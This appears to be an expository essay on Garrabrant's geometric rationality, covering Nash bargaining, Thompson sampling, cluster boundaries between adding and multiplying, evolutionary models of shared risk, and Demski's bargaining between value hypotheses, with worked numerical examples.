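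The standard objection to such preferences is that they expose the couple to a Dutch book, a series of trades that each look good but together lose money. The couple could have chosen Boston as their fallback for free, but they chose Atlanta. When the job offer doesn't come, a bookmaker lets them switch to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they will pay for the option they turned down when it was free.

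Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the trade. They keep to the policy they chose in advance, and Bob accepts a worse result in this world because he would have done so well in the others. Garrabrant applies the same reasoning when no plan was made in advance. If the job offer fell through unexpectedly, the couple could ask what they would have agreed to beforehand and do that.

A result in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* suggests a simple way for the couple to keep the agreement. Garrabrant proves that for any such bargain, the parties' utilities can be rescaled so that the bargain also maximizes their sum. The couple would divide Bob's numbers by 8.2 and Alice's by 4.4, their expected values under the plan. Atlanta then scores 1.49 and Boston 1.40. If the couple bargains once and from then on maximizes the expected sum of the rescaled numbers, it will turn down the bookmaker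 without having to think about California again. When the best bargain is a lottery, however, all the outcomes in it have the same rescaled sum, so the parties also have to commit to accepting the result.

If Alice and Bob don't commit in advance, both can lose. Suppose that after a fair coin toss they can either take 10 each or give 16 to the winner and 5 to the loser. The products of their payoffs are 100 and 80, so if they bargain after the toss, they take 10 each. If they had agreed beforehand on 16 and 5, each would have expected 10.5. But they would have to decide when to strike the bargain. The earlier they do it, the more of what they later learn they must ignore, and Garrabrant's argument doesn't show which date is right. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes the couple's behavior as wise, but lists full protection against Dutch books as an unsolved problem.

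### Does a losing ticket have value?

Philosophers and economists had argued about fair lotteries long before Garrabrant. In a 1967 example by the economist Peter Diamond, someone has to give an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people. Many would rather toss a coin than pick one, even though they consider both outcomes equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson defend this preference in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), arguing that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, and that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself.

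This gives them an answer to an old puzzle. If tossing the coin was better than choosing directly, why not toss it again once it has landed? Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the loser of the first toss would then have had a three-quarter chance overall, and the winner only a quarter, so a second toss would remove the equal chances that made the first worthwhile. But this answer makes the choice depend on the past, and many decision theorists hold that it should depend only on what can still happen.

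The defense works better for people than for hypotheses. Someone who loses a fair toss can reasonably care that she had a chance of winning. It is much harder to see how a false hypothesis benefits from a 40% chance of controlling the agent's action, or why the agent should give up reward to provide that chance.

### Objections from the comments

One commenter objected that Bob could pay Alice more than enough to make up for moving to Boston, and both would be better off than under the original agreement. Garrabrant agreed that if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum and compensate whoever loses. He said he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for compensation to be an obvious option.

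*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how much side payments can change a bargain. Alice and Bob have to divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for 10 million dollars each. Without payments, the Nash bargain gives them 50 tokens each, which wastes half a billion dollars. With payments, Bob takes all the tokens and gives Alice half of the billion dollars he gets for them. If both parties value money linearly and have enough of it, the Nash bargain always maximizes the total and splits the gain equally.

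Transfers like these weaken the case for lotteries between people, but they aren't possible between possible worlds. Once the coin has landed tails, the self that would have seen heads can't send any winnings to the self that saw tails. Garrabrant says going all in would be fine if there were a way to move wealth between worlds.

Another commenter wanted to keep the axioms by making the couple's utility depend on the facts. Atlanta after a failed job application would then be a different outcome from Atlanta when there was never a job, and the couple could rank it differently without contradiction. But the couple's ranking also depends on the odds. With the numbers above, Boston would have been the better fallback if the chance of a job offer had been 10% instead of 80%, even though the facts after a rejection would be the same. To reproduce this, a utility function would have to include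 the offer's original probability.

The most general objection is based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a group and each of its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group adopts any preference all its members share. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. A commenter concluded that Alice and Bob have a procedure for making decisions but no joint preferences, and that calling the procedure a kind of rationality is confusing. Garrabrant had asked the same commenter whether Bob alone can have preferences if the couple can't, and if so, why. Garrabrant thinks a single person can reasonably treat competing desires the way the couple treats Alice and Bob.

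Harsanyi's theorem can't settle the matter, because it assumes that the group satisfies independence, which is the point in dispute. But it does show that nobody can accept all of the theorem's conditions and still strictly prefer a fair lottery. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* finds that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances contradict independence.

A further comment explains why the parties to an agreement might want a lottery even if they don't care about fairness. In its example, two AI systems are considering a merger. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other if at least 60% becomes staples. If the merged system maximizes the sum of these utilities, it will devote itself to whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if only slightly, so the AI with the other goal will refuse to merge.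 Both might agree to a lottery with roughly even chances. Another commenter replied that the two AIs could toss a coin they both trust and then build an ordinary maximizer for the winner's goal. They would then need to randomize only once, and the system they build would never have to violate the independence axiom.

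## Where should adding stop and multiplying begin?

The suitcase lock shows that a Thompson sampler's behavior can depend on what it counts as one hypothesis. Garrabrant calls the line around such a unit the AM-GM boundary, short for arithmetic mean and geometric mean. The agent adds inside the line and multiplies across lines, so it maximizes

G across clusters of [ E within each cluster ]

A cluster is any group of outcomes, hypotheses, desires or people that counts as a single unit from outside. In Thompson sampling, each hypothesis is a cluster that contains all the chance events it leaves open, and in a Nash bargain, each person is a cluster.

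The nesting separates this proposal from ordinary decision theory. An agent that maximized only G would still be an expected-utility maximizer, with a logarithmic utility function. The LessWrong user StrivingForLegibility made this point in a reply to scottviteri, who had asked what a "harmonic rationality" would look like. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic averages, each used alone, describe agents that obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Alice and Bob's behavior requires something like G of E.

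The boundary also gives the word "exploitation" in the post's title a second meaning. In learning theory, an agent exploits when it takes the option that already looks best instead of exploring. Garrabrant adds the everyday meaning of raising a total by taking from some of those who share in it. He permits this inside a cluster ("There is one person there") but not between clusters.

In the wolves example, the expected-reward rule exploits in both senses, because the agent stays home and the no-wolves hypothesis gets no influence. But an agent can exploit in one sense but not the other. The agent that plans many days ahead explores on its first day, even though it adds up rewards across all its hypotheses.

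### Too large and too small

Garrabrant's example of a cluster that is too large is the expected-reward rule, which puts every hypothesis into one sum. Among people, the same mistake produces the utility monster, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined creature that gets far more out of any resource than anyone else. Suppose the monster gets 100 units of welfare from each slice of cake, while ten ordinary people each get 1 unit per slice. With eleven slices, the sum is highest, at 1,100, if the monster eats them all. Giving everyone one slice maximizes the product but lowers the sum to 110.

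Clusters can also be too small. Suppose an agent knows that one action yields 10 units of reward and another yields 1. If each of the eleven possible units is its own cluster, the agent maximizes p^10 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the better action. It therefore takes the worse action one time in eleven, even though it knows the other is better. Garrabrant warns that an agent with clusters this small may choose actions in proportion to their utilities and effectively never maximize.

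The same thing can happen with hypotheses. Suppose one lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and a second always pays 0.5. If the agent treats the 0.7 as chance within a single hypothesis, it always pulls the first lever and averages 0.7. If it instead has one hypothesis that the first lever will pay today and another that it won't, Thompson sampling pulls that lever only 70% of the time and averages 0.64.

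Experience doesn't correct this if the agent splits every future day the same way, because tomorrow's payout is always uncertain. Garrabrant's convergence argument doesn't apply either, because no endless list of random payouts has a positive prior probability. The original AIXI uses only deterministic hypotheses, which makes no difference to an agent that adds across them but would ruin a Thompson sampler.

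### Games in five worlds

In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, Garrabrant (2022) gives an example in which moving the boundary changes the answer. An agent is two-thirds in favor of saving the world and one-third in favor of playing video games. There are five possible worlds, and an hour of effort is twice as likely to save the world in world 2 as in world 1, three times as likely in world 3, and so on. The agent chooses what share of its time, p1 to p5, to spend on saving the world in each.

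The desire to save the world gets a score of p1 + 2p2 + 3p3 + 4p4 + 5p5. If the desire to play is a single cluster, its score is the total time for games, 5 − p1 − p2 − p3 − p4 − p5. The agent then maximizes the first score squared, multiplied by the second score, because the first desire has twice the weight.

| Plan | Share of time for saving the world, worlds 1 to 5 | World-saving score | Total gaming |
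|---|---|---|---|
| Same split in every world | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 10 | 1.67 |
| One gaming cluster | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 2.00 |
| Five gaming clusters | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |

Both scores are higher with one gaming cluster than with an even split. But an agent in world 3, 4 or 5 never plays, and Garrabrant thinks this misrepresents what the desire to play is for. Someone who wants to play a game this evening gains nothing from playing in another possible world. Going only by his desire to play, Garrabrant would choose less total gaming, spread evenly across the worlds, if he had to decide before learning which world he was in.

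He therefore splits the desire into five clusters, one for each world, each with a weight of 1/15 and a score of 1 − pi. The solution follows because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Ten copies of the world-saving score and the five numbers 10i × (1 − pi) add up to 150 whatever the plan, so the product of these fifteen numbers is highest when each is 10. This gives pi = (i − 1)/i.

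The agent now plays at least a fifth of the time in every world. It still makes no effort to save world 1, but this exploits nobody, because the desire to save the world weights all five worlds equally and is better satisfied when effort goes where it does more good.

The new boundary spreads the games out and also raises total gaming from 2 to 2.28. The world-saving score falls by a sixth, even though the two desires have the same total weights as before. With five clusters, a single world without games makes the whole product zero, which gives the desire to play more bargaining power. Whoever chooses how to divide the parties to a bargain can therefore influence its result, so the division needs its own justification.

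The result also depends on how many decisions go into one bargain. If the agent bargained separately in each world, it would return to the even split and play a third of the time in world 5 instead of a fifth. A commenter pointed out that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had found the same problem when they applied Nash bargaining to moral uncertainty. A single bargain over all decisions allows more useful trades, but it is impractical and may depend heavily on the agent's initial probabilities.

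### Commensurability

Garrabrant offers no general rule for where adding should stop and multiplying begin. He is happy for parts of himself to exploit each other in some places but not others, and he says the same of his family, his country and his species. He compares the question to the expanding circle of moral concern. Perhaps the circle of exploitation should eventually be large too, but he suggests that it might be better to keep it small while still learning.

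Two commenters proposed commensurability as the test, which means adding things that can be traded off on a common scale and multiplying things that can't. One of them described commensurability as a willingness to sacrifice. The members of a cluster accept a change that hurts some of them if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. This commenter also thought clusters should perhaps be as large as possible.

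The test works well for the video games, because an extra evening of games in one world doesn't make up for an evening without them in another. It works badly for Thompson sampling. In the wolves example, reward has the same units under both hypotheses and the same agent would get it, so the test would put the hypotheses in one cluster, and the short-sighted agent would never leave home.

The first commenter noticed this difficulty and found it strange to treat one person's different views as incommensurable. The second was comfortable doing so and compared such views to islands, each a simple way of making sense of the world, with no simple route between them. The comparison may fit rival worldviews, but it doesn't fit two hypotheses that differ only about wolves.

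### A small share of a large pool

Garrabrant's closing post, *local memes against geometric rationality*, discusses an argument that depends on how much of the total the agent controls. Suppose 10,000 donors each hold 100 dollars for the same cause. Each can stake it all on a coin toss that either adds 150 dollars or loses the 100. A donor who maximized G over her own fund would refuse, because she might end up with nothing. But if she cares about the cause's million dollars, she should accept, because her 100 dollars are such a small part of the total that multiplying is nearly the same as adding, as it is when bargaining over rewards far above zero.

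This reasoning assumes that the rest of the pool stays fixed while she decides. If all 10,000 donors reason alike and bet on separate coins, the cause will almost certainly end up with about 1.25 million dollars, but if they all bet on the same coin, it has an even chance of losing everything. Garrabrant raises this objection himself and thinks it applies to the effective altruism movement, whose members make many closely correlated decisions.

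### Independent and shared risks

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that when the environment varies at random, natural selection favors individuals who are less averse to risks they run independently than to risks that strike everyone together. The first kind of risk is like each individual flipping a separate coin, and the second is like one coin flipped for everyone.

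Suppose one type of organism, the safe type, always has 2 offspring, and another, the gamblers, has an even chance of 4 or 0.5 (an average over many individuals). If each gambler tosses its own coin, about half of them do well in each generation, so a large population grows by a factor of about (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25 and outgrows the safe type. If a single toss decides for all of them, the population is multiplied by 4 in some generations and by 0.5 in others. Its long-run growth factor is then the square root of 4 × 0.5, about 1.41, which is less than the safe type's 2. After ten generations with five good and five bad tosses, the gamblers have multiplied 32-fold and the safe type 1,024-fold.

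Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, use the same approach to explain random choice. In their example, action a yields 3 offspring in 60% of seasons and none in the rest, and action b does the opposite. An individual has more offspring on average by always choosing a. But if the season is the same for everyone, a population that always chooses a dies out in the first bad one. If a share f of the population chooses a, the logarithm of its long-run growth factor is

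0.6 × ln(3f) + 0.4 × ln(3(1 − f))

which is highest at f = 0.6. Apart from a constant, this is the Thompson objective, with kinds of season in place of hypotheses. The population grows by about 1.53 per generation. If each individual had its own season, always choosing a would be best and the population would grow by 1.8.

Brennan and Lo also treat the case where individuals face both kinds of risk. In a large population, the individuals' separate luck averages out within each generation, and only the shared conditions vary from one generation to the next. The growth factor is then

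G over shared conditions of [ E over individual luck ]

This has the same form as Garrabrant's rule. Here the boundary is fixed between risks that average out across the population and risks that don't, and the zero point is fixed at no offspring. As with bargaining over rewards, the best mixture shifts toward a if the wrong action still yields some offspring.

The rule does not carry over easily to an agent choosing between hypotheses. In the evolutionary models, success compounds and each generation faces new shared conditions, so a type's long-run success is a product over many generations. In Garrabrant's toy model, daily rewards don't multiply each other, and whether a hypothesis is true doesn't change from day to day. The evolutionary models also explain which behavior spreads, not which behavior is good for the individual. An organism that chooses b in Brennan and Lo's example expects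 1.2 offspring instead of 1.8, and gains nothing from the survival of its type.

Even in biology, the distinction between shared and independent risk doesn't always matter. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes a model by Robatto and Szentes in which births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that don't depend on age. When the shared environment switches between a high and a low growth rate, long-run growth depends only on the average of the two rates, so selection favors neither shared nor independent risk. Robson and Samuelson later showed that the distinction generally does matter when fertility or mortality varies with age, though selection doesn't always favor independent risk.

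Robson and Robalino also report experiments in which people chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. A subject earned money for each box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Stacking 25 boxes would maximize average earnings, but subjects facing the laser alone stacked 19.5 on average. They took less risk when 30 other people faced the same laser, even when their choice had no effect on the others' earnings. When a subject's choice did determine what the others earned, the change was about as large as the usual difference in risk taking between men and women. Standard expected utility theory predicts no change, since the subject's own odds are the same.

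### Bargaining between hypotheses about values

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Abram Demski applies bargaining to hypotheses about what is valuable rather than about the environment. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the plan that looks best before it sees any evidence and then sticks to it. Demski asks how a superintelligent machine could do that and still learn what people value.

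In his example, people value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and the machine will soon be able to find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Everything else is worth nothing. In a second version, the hypotheses are "nosy neighbors", which means that the value under each one also depends on what the machine would have done in the other possible world.

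| Policy | Expected value, own world only | Expected value, both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

In the second version, UDT chooses rainbows regardless of the evidence, so a machine that learns that people value puppies still makes only rainbows. UDT gives up all the value under the puppy hypothesis to raise the average by 5, which is the same failure as with the single large cluster.

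Demski's solution is a Nash bargain whose fallback is the policy of an agent that does learn from evidence. Garrabrant's hypotheses have no such fallback. In the second version, Demski's fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90, and no policy gives one of them more without giving the other less. The machine therefore can't switch to making only rainbows. Making the opposite of what people value would tie with the fallback, but the tie disappears if each hypothesis gives even slightly more weight to its own world.

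Demski calls the connection to Garrabrant's work "a bit weak" because his agent still satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The policy the agent settles on also maximizes expected value, though under different probabilities from the ones it started with. In this example, the agent would have to give rainbows a probability of about 47% instead of 50%.

A commenter objected that always making rainbows is the right answer in the second version. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are worth more. Demski replied that people have true values but are unsure what they are, and that his policy is better by those values whatever they are. That claim is too strong here, because if people do value rainbows, always making them is worth 200 and the learning policy is worth only 100. The bargain guarantees at least as much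 value under each hypothesis as a learning agent would produce, but that is a reason to prefer it only for someone who already thinks that agent's behavior is a fair starting point.

The method also fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, since any gain for one is then a loss for the other. Any policy that makes neither of them worse off gives both a gain of zero, so the product of the gains is zero too. The agent is therefore indifferent among these policies, even if some would help all the other hypotheses. Demski suggests that the bargain might include only a winning coalition of hypotheses that very probably contains the true values. He also considers weighting each hypothesis by its probability in the bargain, which would make the result depend less on how the agent divides up its hypotheses.

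### Doing without the boundary

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* asks whether an agent could multiply at every level, so that nobody would have to decide where adding stops. The agent's simplest parts would only count things with a natural zero, such as dollars or bananas. Multiplying two such counts can produce a part that has a target. For example, the product of a temperature and 197.2 minus that temperature is highest at 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit, normal body temperature. But one of the two factors turns negative below 0 or above 197.2 degrees, and the method fails. An agent made of ten parts that each count a different thing may also choose at random among ten actions, which is the failure Garrabrant associates with clusters that are too small.

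Another difficulty is that bargaining between groups doesn't give the same result as bargaining among all their members. Suppose three people can share 12 dollars if they all cooperate, and each gets nothing alone. The Nash bargain gives them 4 dollars each. Suppose two of them then form a group that could earn 2 dollars for each member without the third person. The group's score is the product of its members' earnings, so its fallback is 2 × 2 = 4. If the group bargains with the third person, its members get about 4.31 dollars each and the third person gets 3.38. The two results would agree if the group's fallback were zero, but then its members would have gained nothing by forming it.

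An agent that multiplies at every level therefore still needs to know which groups its parts belong to. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests that groups may form because bargaining takes time and effort, and a smaller group can reach agreement internally with less of both. That could explain where the boundaries between groups arise in practice, but it doesn't show that they are fair.

### Efficiency and autonomy

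The researcher Richard Ngo discussed Garrabrant's distinction in a March 2026 essay on the limits of economic reasoning. He suspects that arithmetic rationality is closely related to economic thinking, which aims at efficiency, and that geometric rationality is closely related to the political thinking that protects the independence of people and groups. He argues that arithmetic rationality, taken too far, produces agents that don't function internally, so geometric rationality has to govern it from above.

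One of Ngo's cases is a tax on the value of land. Economists like such taxes because they move land to more productive uses. But a group that runs a community center on its land would owe as much as a business on the same plot, and might have to sell. He also argues that free trade made the United States richer but left even its military supply chains dependent on China.

Ngo leaves open how to draw the boundary in a principled way. In the land tax example, the boundary affects who should get the plot. If the whole town is one cluster, the business should have it whenever it produces more there, but if each group is its own cluster, the community center has a claim to a share however little it earns. People who disagree about the tax would probably disagree about the clusters too.
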